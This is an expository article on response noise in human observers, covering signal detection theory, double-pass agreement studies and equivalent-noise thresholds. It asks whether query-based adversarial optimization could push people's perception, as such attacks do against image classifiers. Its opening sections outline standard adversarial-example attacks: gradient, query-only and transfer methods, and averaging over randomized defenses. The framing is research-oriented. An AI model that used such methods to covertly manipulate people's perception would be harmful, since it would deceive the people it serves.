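# Response noise in human observers as an obstacle to iterative optimization

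## Response noise and the optimizer's problem

People who see or hear the same thing twice often give different answers. Response noise is all of this variation in a person's answers to an identical stimulus, from any cause, such as random activity in the nervous system, a lapse of attention, or pressing the wrong button. It limits how well anyone can predict a single answer. It also creates a problem for iterative optimization, which improves something by making many small changes and keeping the ones that help. When a person judges each change, a different answer may be due to the change or only to chance.

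An optimizer (a researcher or a computer program) might try to make a photograph of an omelet look more like a cat. It makes two versions of the current picture with small, opposite changes, one a step toward cat and the other a step away, without knowing which is which. It shows both to a person, asks which looks more like a cat, keeps the chosen version and repeats. If the person always picked the more cat-like version, a hundred comparisons would move the picture a hundred steps toward cat. But if the person glances away once and guesses wrong, the less cat-like version becomes the current picture, and the optimizer needs one correct answer to get back to where it was. The optimizer can't tell from the answer that it was a mistake, because "the left one" is the same answer whether it was based on the picture or on chance.

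Real comparisons of this kind are much noisier than one slip in a hundred, which would hardly matter. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, ran the comparison without the repetition. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph, left both on the screen until the person chose, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. One version carried a pattern, generated using neural networks, that pushed the networks' classification toward "cat", and the other carried a pattern that pushed it toward a different class, such as "truck". At the smallest size of change, where no pixel moved by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, participants picked the version altered toward the class in the question on 52% of trials. A neural network not used to make the images picked that version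 on 85.3%.

Across 389 participants, 52% was reliably above chance, but an optimizer that acts on every answer would gain little from it. In a hundred comparisons it would average 52 steps forward and 48 back, a net gain of four, with a standard deviation of about ten. In nearly four runs out of ten, the picture would end up no more cat-like than it started. The 52% is an average over people and pictures, so some comparisons would go better. But it was measured with finished patterns that networks had optimized with full information, and a first blind change would probably influence people less.

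### What an attacker can see

Machine learning has a well-developed counterpart to this procedure, in which the observer is an image classifier and the optimizer is an attacker. The attacker wants an adversarial example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one and makes the network give the wrong output. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) define it formally in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* If a classifier f gives an image i its correct label l, the altered image i + δ is adversarial when f(i + δ) ≠ l and the size of δ is below a small limit ε. In the targeted version, the attacker also picks the wrong label in advance. In their example, a standard network labels a photograph of bananas as a crocodile, a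 baseball or a power drill, depending on the pattern added, with no pixel changed by more than 1% of its range.

An adversarial example must cause a mistake, but the change to the image can be visible, although people often assume otherwise. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that requiring invisibility would rule out adversarial examples for humans by definition, because a change in how a person classifies an image is a change in what the person perceives.

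Attackers usually find δ with a gradient, which lists how much the network's output would change if each color value of each pixel changed slightly. For a color image of 256 by 256 pixels, the list has 196,608 entries. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes them all in one pass. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that moving every value by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry, was enough to change a network's classification. Later attacks repeat this step many times.

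A white-box attack can compute gradients through its target. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term more broadly, for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A query-only attack can use only the target's answers. A query is one presentation of an input, with one answer returned; when the target is a person, a query is a trial. Some classifiers return scores, such as their confidence in each class, while others return only the chosen class, called a hard label. The person in the omelet example gives hard labels.

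An attacker without a gradient has to estimate one using probes, which are small trial changes to the input that test which direction moves the answer. This works well against machines even when the attacker gets no scores. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Attackers can also avoid querying the target by building the adversarial example on a substitute model whose parameters they know and hoping that it transfers, meaning that it fools the real target too. Veerabadran and colleagues made their images this way. Response noise disrupts optimization only when a person's answers guide the search. With this method, nobody asks the person anything until the image is finished, so noise only makes the result harder to measure.

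### A model of a noisy answer

Estimating how chance answers affect the optimizer requires a model of where they come from. The usual choice is signal detection theory, which OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes as a framework for decisions based on noisy, imperfect evidence. The theory assumes that each stimulus produces a single number inside the observer, the internal response. In the omelet case, this number would represent cat-likeness. The internal response is the sum of a mean that depends on the stimulus and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. When asked "does this look like a cat?", the observer answers yes if the internal response exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion.

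Suppose the original picture has a mean internal response of 0 and an altered picture a mean of 1.81, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion is 0.52. The altered picture then gets a "yes" on 90% of trials and the original on 30%. An experimenter sees only these percentages and must infer the distance between the means from them. The 90% puts the criterion 1.28 standard deviations below the altered picture's mean, and the 30% puts it 0.52 above the original's, so the means are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. This distance is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The figures come from an exercise in WISE's online tutorial *Signal Detection*. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for three popular tasks.

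Sensitivity and criterion are separate quantities, and an optimizer that confuses them will produce misleading results. Suppose the person grows less strict over the session and the criterion falls from 0.52 to 0.25. The original picture then gets a "yes" on 40% of trials instead of 30%. An optimizer that only counts yeses would record this as progress, although the picture has not changed.

Forced choice removes most of this problem. In a two-alternative forced choice the observer sees both pictures and must pick one, and the model assumes that the observer picks whichever produced the larger internal response. The difference between the two responses has a mean of d′. Both responses carry noise, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2. It follows that

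P(the observer picks the altered picture) = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. A d′ of 1.81 gives 90%. Running the formula the other way, a rate of 52% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07. If one treats the participants of Veerabadran and colleagues as a single observer, the two pictures differed by seven hundredths of a standard deviation of the noise. The formula contains no criterion. A habit of choosing the left-hand picture can still distort the count, and the optimizer has to randomize the sides.

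The probability in this formula is a response probability, the chance that an observer gives a particular answer to a particular stimulus. It changes smoothly with the picture only because the observer is noisy. In the yes/no task, a noiseless observer would answer "no" to a picture well below the criterion and to every small variation of it, so the attacker would learn nothing until a change was big enough to cross the criterion. A noisy observer's rate of "yes" answers rises gradually as the picture moves toward the criterion. Noise therefore makes each answer less reliable, but it also lets very small changes affect the rate of "yes" answers.

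### External and internal noise

The randomness in the model can come from the stimulus or from the observer. External noise is random variation that the experimenter adds to the stimulus, such as a computer-generated pattern of specks over a picture. The experimenter can store the pattern and show exactly the same specks again. Internal noise is a random quantity that the model adds inside the observer to explain the response noise recorded in an experiment. Nobody can store or replay internal noise, which combines everything that made the answers vary, such as the firing of neurons or a sneeze.

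The variances of independent noise sources add. If external noise alone gives the internal response a standard deviation of 1, and internal noise has a standard deviation of r in the same units, the total standard deviation is √(1 + r²), where r is the noise ratio. With r = 1, a d′ that would have been 1.81 under external noise alone falls to 1.28, and forced-choice accuracy drops from 90% to 82%. Experimenters can estimate r by showing the same trials twice with identical external noise, so any change of answer must come from the observer. In typical detection experiments, people repeat their earlier answer on only about three trials in four.

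An optimizer can remove external noise by freezing it, so that both versions of the picture have the same specks. The omelet comparison has no external noise. The optimizer can reduce the effect of internal noise only by collecting more answers and averaging them. Some machine learning defenses deliberately make a classifier draw fresh random numbers at every query. If an attacker cannot fix those numbers, they act much like internal noise.

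The Gaussian model does not describe every source of variation well. Veerabadran and colleagues note that when a participant is not paying attention, the choice on that trial is a coin flip. If that happened on one trial in five, a true rate of 52% would appear as 51.6%. Pure guessing weakens the signal but does not reverse its direction, so the optimizer can still use it, though it needs somewhat more trials.

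### Blocked, or only more expensive

The standard attacks do not suit human targets, which raised the question of whether anyone could run such an optimization on a person. Elsayed and colleagues observed that many algorithms for making adversarial examples need the target's architecture and parameters, and nobody has these for a brain. Wichmann and Geirhos went further, saying that the usual methods cannot work on human perception because it "is stochastic, sequence dependent and does not provide gradients".

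These obstacles are not equally serious. Missing gradients stop a white-box attack, but query-only attacks don't need them. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) remark in *PopSkipJump* that an attack which uses only final decisions can target anything it can query often enough, "in principle, even humans". They also say that existing attacks of this type typically fail when the answers are noisy, and they built one that tolerates noise. They model a random classifier's answers to repeated queries with the same image as independent draws from one fixed distribution, and they list noisy human answers among the things this model could describe. If the model holds for people, enough repetitions give the response probability to any desired precision, and randomness alone cannot prevent an optimizer from finding the right direction.

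Sequence dependence is more worrying. When an answer depends on earlier ones, or the observer gets tired, or their criterion drifts, repeated answers no longer come from the same distribution. Their average may then not describe any actual state of the observer.

Noise also changes what counts as a successful attack. The definition of an adversarial example starts from an image with f(i) = l, which treats the observer as having one fixed answer. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, which flashed images for 63 to 71 milliseconds, people were right about unaltered images only around 75% of the time, according to Wichmann and Geirhos. Under those conditions, a single wrong answer to an altered image doesn't show that the alteration caused the error. With a noisy observer, it makes sense to target the response probability and judge an attack by how much it shifts that probability.

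Response noise may either prevent the optimizer from identifying the right direction, however many trials it runs, or only increase the number of trials needed to extract that direction from the response probabilities. The second hypothesis follows almost trivially from the signal detection model, since any d′ above zero becomes detectable with enough trials. But the model assumes a stable observer, and whether people are stable enough is part of what is in dispute.

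The distinction also becomes less clear when we consider the number of trials. Recent query-only attacks need up to about 1,000 queries against classifiers, most of which always give the same answer to the same input. Participants in the study by Elsayed and colleagues each completed between 140 and 950 trials, so one person in one study gives roughly as many answers as an attack would need without noise. If noise increased that number a hundredfold, it would in practice block an attack on that person, though perhaps not on a crowd whose members respond alike.

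A failed attack might not be due to noise, either. Wichmann and Geirhos propose the "crocodile conjecture", that no change of at most 1% per pixel will make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile. They argue that people recognize objects largely by shape, which such small changes cannot alter much. If they are right, an optimizer would fail to find such a change even with unlimited, noise-free answers. It might still influence milder judgments, such as which of two omelets is more cat-like. Any test of the two hypotheses has to determine whether noise is hiding an effective change or no such change exists.

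Experiments on people measure how large the internal noise is, and the number of trials needed can be calculated from its size if the answers are independent. Attacks on randomized classifiers show whether averaging works in practice. For example, expectation over transformation (EOT) optimizes the average outcome over a defense's random choices. Classifiers don't get tired, so successful attacks on them provide little evidence about drift or fatigue. Studying those effects requires optimization with people in the loop.

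## Double-pass experiments: how often people contradict themselves

A double-pass experiment measures internal noise by showing a person the same set of trials twice. In a typical experiment, each trial has two patches of random specks, and the person must say which one also contains a faint disk. The experimenter runs 100 trials with new specks on each, stores the images, and later shows all 100 again, usually without telling the person that they are repeats.

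The experimenter then computes two numbers. Percent correct is the share of all answers that were right. Agreement is the share of repeated trials on which the person gave the same answer both times, right or wrong. Someone pressing buttons at random would reach 50% agreement.

Estimating how noisy a person is requires percent correct as well as agreement, because people with different amounts of internal noise can agree with themselves equally often. Suppose one person is right 85% of the time and makes mistakes that have nothing to do with the specks. This person will be right twice on 72.25% of trials and wrong twice on 2.25%, which makes 74.5% agreement. Another person who is right only 76% of the time can reach about the same agreement if the specks cause many of the mistakes, because those mistakes tend to recur on the second pass. The first person's internal noise is much larger than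 the effect of the specks, while the second person's is equal to it.

### From two percentages to a noise ratio

On some trials the specks happen to make the disk stand out, and on others they form something disk-like in the wrong patch. Each trial therefore has its own response probability. Let p be the chance that the person answers one particular trial correctly. Over two showings, the person is right twice with probability p² and wrong twice with probability (1 − p)². Averaged over all trials, this gives

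agreement = C² + (1 − C)² + 2V,

where C is the overall fraction correct and V is the variance of p from trial to trial. If the specks had no influence, p would be the same on every trial, V would be zero, and agreement would be as low as it can be for that C. If there were no internal noise, every p would be 0 or 1 and agreement would be 100%.

Signal detection theory connects V to the noise ratio r. In a forced choice, the observer picks the patch with the larger internal response. Let e be the effect of the specks on the difference between the two responses, scaled so that its standard deviation is 1. The internal noise in that difference then has standard deviation r, and

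p(e) = Φ((m + e)/r), with m = d′√((1 + r²)/2).

Here m is the average lead of the correct patch, in the same units as e. Averaging p(e) over all values of e gives back the formula for percent correct, C = Φ(d′/√2). The specks have the same effect on both passes but the internal noise is new each time, so the correlation between the two passes is 1/(1 + r²), the share of the total variance that comes from the specks.

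To analyze real data, an experimenter runs this in reverse. Percent correct gives d′, and the experimenter then looks for the value of r that predicts the observed agreement. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, find both values at once, using a computer search for the pair that comes closest to the two percentages. (They write percent correct as Φ(d′/2), because they define d′ for the whole trial and not for a single patch. Their d′ for the same observer is √2 times larger, but r is the same.)

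Suppose a person is right on 76% of trials, which corresponds to a d′ of 1, and repeats 71.5% of answers. If the specks had no influence, agreement would be 0.76² + 0.24², or about 63.5%. The remaining 8 points equal 2V, so V is 0.04, and p varies between trials with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A noise ratio r of 1.3 produces this much variation, and the correlation between passes is then 0.37. If the experimenter removed the disk, the formula would simplify to ½ + arcsin(0.37)/π, and the same person would repeat 62% of answers. The next table gives the results for other noise ratios.

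| Noise ratio r | Correlation between passes | Agreement with no signal | Agreement at d′ = 1 (76% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 72% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 67% | 75% |
| 1.3 | 0.37 | 62% | 71% |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 56% | 68% |
| Internal noise only | 0 | 50% | 64% |

In the last column, agreement falls by only 7 points as r rises from 1 to 2, which makes r hard to measure precisely. With 300 repeated trials, agreement has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and an error of that size in the example would change the estimate of r from 1.3 to about 1.0 or 1.7. Experimenters therefore need many trials or many observers. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* (Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri, 2012) cites work that puts the method's precision at 10–20%, depending on the number of trials and observers.

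A preference for one answer can also distort the estimate, and more trials don't fix this. An observer who always pressed the left key would agree with themselves perfectly, so the formulas above would give an internal noise of zero. Ahumada derived versions of the equations that allow for such a preference.

Drift is harder to deal with. If the observer's criterion moves between the passes, some answers change, and the method counts those changes as internal noise. Averaging repeated answers removes only the noise that is independent from trial to trial, and two passes are not enough to separate that part of r from drift. Experimenters can limit drift by repeating trials soon after their first showing, but an r measured that way leaves out slower changes that would affect a long optimization.

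### Estimates from hearing and vision

Green first drew attention to the size of the effect in 1964, estimating r at about 1 for listeners who tried to detect faint sounds. Some early experiments used more than two passes. In *Reliability of Ratings in an Auditory Signal‐Detection Experiment* (Nixon and Bell, 1971), four listeners rated the same 100 recordings on ten occasions. Half the recordings contained a tone in noise and half contained only noise. The listeners rated the recordings with the tone more consistently.

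Burgess and Colborne worked out the standard way of computing r in 1988. In a simple visual detection task, they measured a ratio of 0.75, give or take 0.1, so their observers had somewhat less internal noise than external noise. According to Murray and colleagues, the ratio rose when the signal was a very faint pattern of stripes, but not when it was a faint disk. Burgess and Colborne suspected that their observers were unsure where to look for the stripes and so responded to specks in irrelevant places.

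In *Signal but not noise changes with perceptual learning*, Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999) studied how practice affects response noise. Participants identified patterns such as faces from ten alternatives under heavy visual noise, and their percentages imply an r of about 1.1. Over several days, performance improved by up to 400%, but agreement between the two passes did not change. The participants had learned to extract more from the image, but their responses were no less noisy. Training an optimizer's participants might therefore increase the d′ produced by each change to the picture, but it can't be relied on to reduce r.

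Neri (2010) collected the broadest set of estimates, combining 20 data sets from 40 participants. Later researchers, including Diependaele and colleagues, use it as a benchmark. Some participants listened for bursts of sound, and others watched for bars, moving dots, depth patterns or details of natural scenes. They answered yes or no, or chose among two, four or eight alternatives. In every experiment, the last 50 trials of each 100-trial block repeated the first 50 in a new order, and the participants did not notice.

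Across 419 estimates, the mean r was 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.75, so people's own variability usually affected their answers in these tasks more than the noise on the screen or in the headphones. The distribution had a long tail of high values, and averaging the logarithms gives a slightly lower typical value of 1.2. The number of alternatives had little effect on r.

The type of stimulus made more of a difference. The ratio averaged 1.7 in hearing experiments and 1.3 in visual ones, although d′ was about the same in both. Visual tasks that relied on stereo depth averaged 1.9, and natural scenes gave 1.3 to 1.4. Tasks with simple bars and disks gave 0.8 to 0.9, which agrees with Burgess and Colborne's results for similar tasks. The stereo stimuli were simple but had some of the highest ratios, so these differences don't show that more complex perception is noisier.

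Neri discarded about 11% of the original estimates because they fell below 0.2 or above 5, where the method becomes unreliable. Many of these were probably just imprecise, since they rested on fewer trials (about 400 on average, against 570 for the rest). Including them would have raised the mean to 1.8, so if the exclusion biased the mean, it made people look less noisy than they are.

The noise ratio r also limits how well people can do these tasks. Efficiency is the square of an observer's d′ divided by the square of a perfect observer's d′ for the same images. Someone who used the image perfectly but had internal noise would have an efficiency of 1/(1 + r²), or about 0.4 for an r of 1.3. The spread in Neri's estimates corresponds to limits from 0.2 to 0.7. Murray and colleagues mention an experiment on judging contrast with efficiencies as high as 0.83, which would require an r of no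 more than about 0.45, though the standard error was 0.15.

These ratios are all relative to the external noise the experimenter chose. An r of 1.3 means that internal noise was 1.3 times as large as the effect of those particular specks. The ratio doesn't apply directly to a clean photograph, partly because external noise itself induces some of the internal noise. Burgess modeled this effect in *On Observer Internal Noise* (1986).

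White and Burge (2024), in *Sources of uncertainty in human stereo-depth perception in natural images and scenes*, cut thousands of small patches from stereo photographs of outdoor scenes and showed them in pairs, each patch for a quarter of a second. Observers said whether the second patch looked nearer or farther than the first. Differences between natural patches with the same depth at the center took the place of external noise such as artificial specks. Three observers, two of them the researchers, each answered 10,000 different trials twice.

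For the observer whose results White and Burge show in detail, the correlation between passes averaged about 0.5, which means an r of about 1. Across conditions it ranged from 0.40 (an r of about 1.2) to 0.73 (about 0.6). Observers found patches from bumpy surfaces harder to judge, but their answers to these patches were more repeatable, apparently because the bumps misled a person in the same direction each time. When White and Burge digitally flattened the patches, the judgments became more accurate and less repeatable.

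So a high error rate does not always mean high internal noise. The natural patches also had similar effects on all three observers, who differed mainly in how much internal noise they had. If this holds more widely, researchers could pool answers from different people to estimate an image's effect, but three observers are too few to establish it.

When an optimizer makes tiny changes, observers must choose between two pictures that are almost equally good answers, so they perform close to chance. Most double-pass experiments are run at around 75% correct, and people might behave differently when they have almost no evidence. According to one theory, called posterior probability matching, a person who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being correct gives that answer 70% of the time, instead of always choosing the likelier one. Such a person would be reasonably consistent on easy trials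 but would answer almost at random on the hardest ones. If an experimenter assumed ordinary internal noise, their estimate of r would rise steeply as performance fell.

Murray and colleagues tested this with three practiced observers, who each judged the order of a faint black disk and a faint white disk in almost 10,000 trials. For a matching observer with no other noise, the apparent r would have risen from 0.93 at 75% correct to 1.89 at 58%. The real observers' r stayed roughly constant over this range. Gold and colleagues had also found an approximately constant r, from just above 10% correct (chance in their task) to nearly 100%. The simple noise model therefore seems to hold for practiced people even when their performance is fairly low, though 58% correct is well above the 52% that participants reached in the cat comparison of Veerabadran and colleagues.

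The evidence on beginners is weaker. Murray and colleagues gave 22 inexperienced students a shorter version of the task and found higher ratios than in the practiced observers. The researchers could rule out matching as the only source of randomness, but not matching combined with internal noise. It is unclear how the higher ratios fit with Gold and colleagues' finding that practice leaves the noise unchanged. Each student repeated only 200 trials, split between two difficulty levels, so the individual estimates are very rough. Most people available for iterative optimization would resemble these students more than the practiced observers.

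### How predictable single answers are

Internal noise limits how accurately even a perfect model of a person's vision can predict that person's next answer from the stimulus. The best strategy is to predict the more likely answer on every trial. If a person chooses the left patch on 80% of showings, a model that predicts "left" each time is right on 80% of them.

The agreement rate, α, sets bounds on this best possible score. For a two-alternative task, *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* gives a lower bound of α and an upper bound of (1 + √(2α − 1))/2. With 75% agreement, the best model would match between 75% and 85% of a person's answers.

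The exact value depends on how the randomness is spread over the trials. Suppose a person is completely certain on half of the trials and guesses on the other half. Agreement is then 75%, and the best score is also 75% because no model can predict the guesses. If the person instead gives the likelier answer 85% of the time on every trial, agreement is again about 75%, but the best score is 85%. Agreement alone cannot distinguish these two cases, yet the second is much better for an optimizer because every trial provides some information, whereas half of the trials in the first case provide none.

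For the experiments in Neri's collection, the bounds were 70% and 84%. Models can get close to the lower one. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* fitted models to five people's judgments of visual boundaries, using 3,000 images per person, and tested them on 1,000 others that each person had judged twice. The better models matched a person's answers about as often as the person matched their own, typically to within about 2 percentage points.

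These limits apply to models given only the stimulus. A model also given measurements of the person's brain might predict part of the internal noise. Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026, *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*) looked for such a predictor in the alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical activity that repeats about ten times a second. They recorded it with scalp electrodes while six people each did 6,020 trials, trying to detect a striped patch that appeared in noise for 8 milliseconds.

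People's sensitivity (d′) was about 0.21 higher when the patch appeared at the best point of the alpha cycle than at the worst, while their criterion did not change measurably. Many of the stimuli appeared twice, and people's two answers agreed 1 to 2 percentage points more often when both showings fell in the better half of the cycle.

Pilipenko and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in internal noise. The rise in agreement is weak evidence for that, because a higher d′ makes answers more repeatable even when r stays the same. At an r of 1, the difference in d′ between the two halves of the cycle, about 0.12, would by itself raise agreement by about one point. The hit and false-alarm rates are better evidence. In the good half, people detected slightly more of the real patches (71% instead of 69%) and raised slightly fewer false alarms (15% instead of 16%), whereas amplifying everything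 would have increased both. The effect is small, so timing each picture to the alpha rhythm would remove very little of the response noise. An optimizer without electrodes has to treat the part that depends on the rhythm as random too.

### Easy and plainly visible stimuli

The figure of three repeated answers in four comes from tasks that experimenters made difficult. They adjusted the signal until people were right about 75% of the time, because a double pass is uninformative if everyone is always right. White and Burge chose their depth differences for the same reason. The figure therefore doesn't apply to easy tasks, such as recognizing a dog in a clear photograph.

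In the noise model, agreement depends heavily on how difficult the task is. With the observer's noise fixed at r = 1.3, agreement is 62% with no signal, 71% at a d′ of 1, and 97% at a d′ of 3, where the observer is right 98% of the time. When the signal is strong, the noise is rarely large enough to change the answer.

For very easy tasks, accuracy alone guarantees high agreement. Two answers to the same picture can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, so a person who is right 99% of the time must give the same answer both times for at least 98% of pictures.

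Diependaele and colleagues measured consistency with stimuli that people could see clearly. They used data from a Dutch experiment in which 39 people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Each string stayed on the screen until the person answered, usually for up to a second and a half. Each person judged more than 28,000 strings, and the 50th block of 500 was an exact repeat of the first. For most people, several weeks and over 20,000 other decisions separated the two blocks, so they could hardly have remembered their earlier answers.

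Participants gave the same answer on 83% of the repeated strings. This corresponds to an r of about 0.6, less than half the average in Neri's collection, and d′ was about 2. The calculation treats differences in how word-like the strings are as the external noise. More accurate participants also had a lower r. Extending that trend down to a d′ of 1 gives an r within the usual range for perception experiments, so Diependaele and colleagues attribute the lower noise mainly to the task being easier. Learning probably caused a small part of the inconsistency, since participants were 5% more accurate on real words on the second pass.

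Consistency varied widely between strings. People repeated 90% of their answers to non-words but only 76% of those to words, and rare words accounted for most of the gap. The best possible model would predict 90–95% of answers for words that occur more than ten times per million, but would do little better than chance for the rarest words. Poor visibility cannot explain the difference, because the letters of a rare word are as easy to see as those of a common one. People were unsure whether the rare words existed, and many of their answers were guesses.

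The measurement closest to everyday object recognition comes from Alvarez and Konkle, in *Decision-margin consistency*. They had 45 people sort 160 pictures of objects into 16 categories and showed each picture twice. But a filter had reduced the pictures to edges, and each appeared only briefly before another image replaced it, which kept accuracy down to 80%.

Alvarez and Konkle used Cohen's kappa to measure how consistently answers were right or wrong. Kappa is 0 when two sets of answers match only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they match perfectly. It was 0.54 between a person's first and second answers, compared with 0.31 between two different people. At 80% accuracy, these values mean that a person was right both times or wrong both times on about 85% of pictures, and that two people were both right or both wrong on about 78%.

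Although individual answers were quite unreliable, the group averages were consistent. For each picture, Alvarez and Konkle calculated the share of people who were right on the first showing and on the second. The two shares correlated at 0.94 across pictures. The pictures had stable response probabilities for the group as a whole, and 45 people were enough to estimate which pictures were harder. Getting the same information about one person takes much more work. By their simulations, they would have to show that person a single picture 300 times to measure a 75% chance of success to within 5 points.

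None of these experiments used intact photographs of common objects with unlimited viewing time. The results for common words and the arithmetic for easy tasks suggest that people would name such objects very consistently. People become less accurate, and so probably less consistent, when the photograph appears only for an instant, as in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues.

High consistency in naming objects would also be little help to the optimizer with the omelet. Nearly everyone would call the picture an omelet every time, but the optimizer needs people to judge which of two almost identical omelets looks more like a cat. Both pictures are plainly visible, but the difference between them is tiny, so the comparison is as hard as a detection task with almost no signal. If people had a 52% chance of picking the altered version on every such trial, they would repeat only 50.1% of their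 answers, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips. Agreement would be higher if people consistently favored the altered version in some pairs and the other version in others, and a double pass with these pictures would show whether they do.

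## Equivalent-noise experiments and the kinds of noise inside an observer

A double-pass experiment gives internal noise as a multiple of the effect of the noise the experimenter added to the picture. Optimization also requires knowing how big a change to the picture must be to stand out from the internal noise. Equivalent-noise experiments express internal noise in the units of the stimulus, without showing any trial twice.

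A person trying to detect faint stripes on a blank screen might need a contrast of 3%, called the threshold, to be right 76% of the time. The experimenter then adds increasing amounts of external noise. Weak external noise barely affects the threshold because the person's internal noise is much larger. Once the external noise is larger, the threshold rises in proportion to it. A graph of threshold against external noise is therefore flat at first and then bends upward. The bend is at the person's equivalent noise, the level at which the external noise has the same effect as the internal noise.

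Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, derive the standard model from signal detection theory. It can be written as

threshold² = k(σ_ext² + σ_eq²),

where σ_ext is the standard deviation of the external noise and σ_eq is the equivalent noise. The constant k is 1 for someone who uses the noisy picture perfectly and higher for everyone else.

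Two thresholds are enough to find the model's two unknowns, as Pelli and Farell (1999) explain in *Why use noise?* Suppose an observer's threshold is 3% on a blank screen and 5% with external noise of 2%. The squared threshold rises from 9 to 25 when the noise variance rises by 4, so k is 16/4 = 4. On the blank screen 9 = 4σ_eq², so the equivalent noise is 1.5%. The observer sees a blank screen as if it had 1.5% noise, and needs twice as much contrast as a perfect observer would with the same noise.

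At this threshold, d′ is 1. If d′ is proportional to contrast, stripes of 0.3% contrast would give a d′ of 0.1, and the person would pick the striped patch 53% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the visual system responds disproportionately weakly to very faint patterns.

### From dark light to equivalent noise

The method grew out of research on night vision. In 1956 Barlow modeled the detection of faint flashes by assuming that the eye produces random events that a person cannot tell from real light. He later described these events as a "dark light", the dim light that would produce as many of them. Electrical engineers describe amplifier noise in much the same way.

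In 1964, Nagaraja measured thresholds with and without added visual noise. Barlow later made clear that comparing such thresholds with those of a perfect observer would separate people's noise from their efficiency. In 1981, Burgess and colleagues and, independently, Pelli made the full set of measurements. *The quantum efficiency of vision* (Pelli, 1990) used equivalent noise to split Barlow's overall measure of visual efficiency into two factors.

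Pelli and Farell report that people need very different contrasts to detect a letter and to identify it, but that their equivalent noise is about the same in both tasks and only their efficiency differs. For small letters the noise comes mostly from the randomness of light, and for large ones it arises in the visual cortex. If judgments of cat-likeness work the same way, asking a better question could raise d′ but would not reduce the person's noise.

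Equivalent noise depends on how strongly an observer responds to the stimulus as well as on how random the observer is. Suppose blur in the eye halves the contrast of everything on the screen before the internal noise is added. The external noise then has to be twice as strong to match the internal noise, so the equivalent noise doubles, although the person is no more random than before. Baldwin and colleagues found something similar in five observers, who were worse at detecting fine stripes than broad ones. When the observers also compared stripes of different contrasts, their results pointed to a weaker response to the fine stripes, rather than the greater internal noise that one would infer from the equivalent-noise method. An optimizer would need the same number of trials either way, since d′ depends only on the ratio of the response to the noise.

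### Fixed noise and noise that grows

Additive noise is internal noise that stays the same whatever is on the screen. Induced noise grows with the external noise. If its standard deviation is m times that of the external noise, a perfectly efficient observer's threshold follows

threshold² = σ_add² + (1 + m²)σ_ext²,

where σ_add is the additive noise. This has the same form as the first equation, so thresholds alone cannot show whether a person is inefficient or has induced noise. The two thresholds in the example fit both of these people:

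| | Inefficient, no induced noise | Efficient, with induced noise |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | 1.5% | 3% |
| Induced noise factor m | 0 | 1.7 |
| Threshold on a blank screen | 3% | 3% |
| Threshold with 2% external noise | 5% | 5% |
| Agreement at threshold, 2% external noise | 79% | 67% |
| Agreement at threshold, 10% external noise | 95% | 69% |

The last two rows show what a double pass would add. Under strong external noise, the first person answers very consistently because the specks determine nearly every answer, while the second stays inconsistent because their internal noise grows with the external noise. An experimenter who had only the thresholds and assumed no induced noise would underestimate the second person's additive noise by half.

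*Internal noise measures in coarse and fine motion direction discrimination tasks* (Orchard, Dakin and van Boxtel, 2022) used a double pass to look for induced noise. People watched 200 moving dots for three quarters of a second and said whether the dots' average direction was clockwise or anticlockwise of vertical. That average was 22° from vertical in the coarse task and 5° in the fine task. The external noise was the spread of the dots' directions. Each person judged 100 different displays twice at each of eight noise levels.

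Internal noise rose steeply with the spread of the dots. The average m was 1.70 in the coarse task and 1.72 in the fine task, which had different participants. Additive noise was about 15° in the fine task but couldn't be measured in the coarse task because it was too easy. The fine-task figures come from 27 people, after Orchard and colleagues excluded ten others whose results the model fitted poorly.

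They attribute the induced noise to the decision stage, suggesting that people's criterion varies more when the display is more variable. People's accuracy implied that they were averaging only about 14 of the 200 dots. A simpler possibility is that they averaged a different 14 each time, which would make their answers vary more when the dots differed more from one another.

Vilidaite and Baker (2017), in *Individual differences in internal noise are consistent across two measurement techniques*, got a different result for contrast. Seven observers detected stripes. The external noise randomly changed the contrast of the stripes instead of adding specks, because specks can suppress the visual system's response as well as add noise. The linear model fitted the thresholds well. In strong noise, the thresholds were close to those of a perfect observer, whereas an m of 1.7 would have doubled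 them, so any induced noise was small.

Yet when Vilidaite and Baker used the thresholds to predict agreement in a double pass, observers were less consistent than predicted, especially in the strongest noise. A model with a nonlinear response to contrast came closer but still predicted too much agreement. Induced noise could explain the gap, but Vilidaite and Baker doubt it because an earlier experiment designed to detect such noise found none. They suggest instead that observers sometimes pressed the wrong button, favored the first or second stimulus, or followed "superstitious" habits such as switching away from the previous answer. A double pass measures all of these as internal noise, but a threshold measurement may largely miss them.

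Slips of this kind cannot explain the results with moving dots, because people in the coarse task were almost perfect when all the dots moved together, so they rarely pressed the wrong button. Induced noise seems to be large in some tasks and small or absent in others. Nobody has measured it for judgments like the cat comparison.

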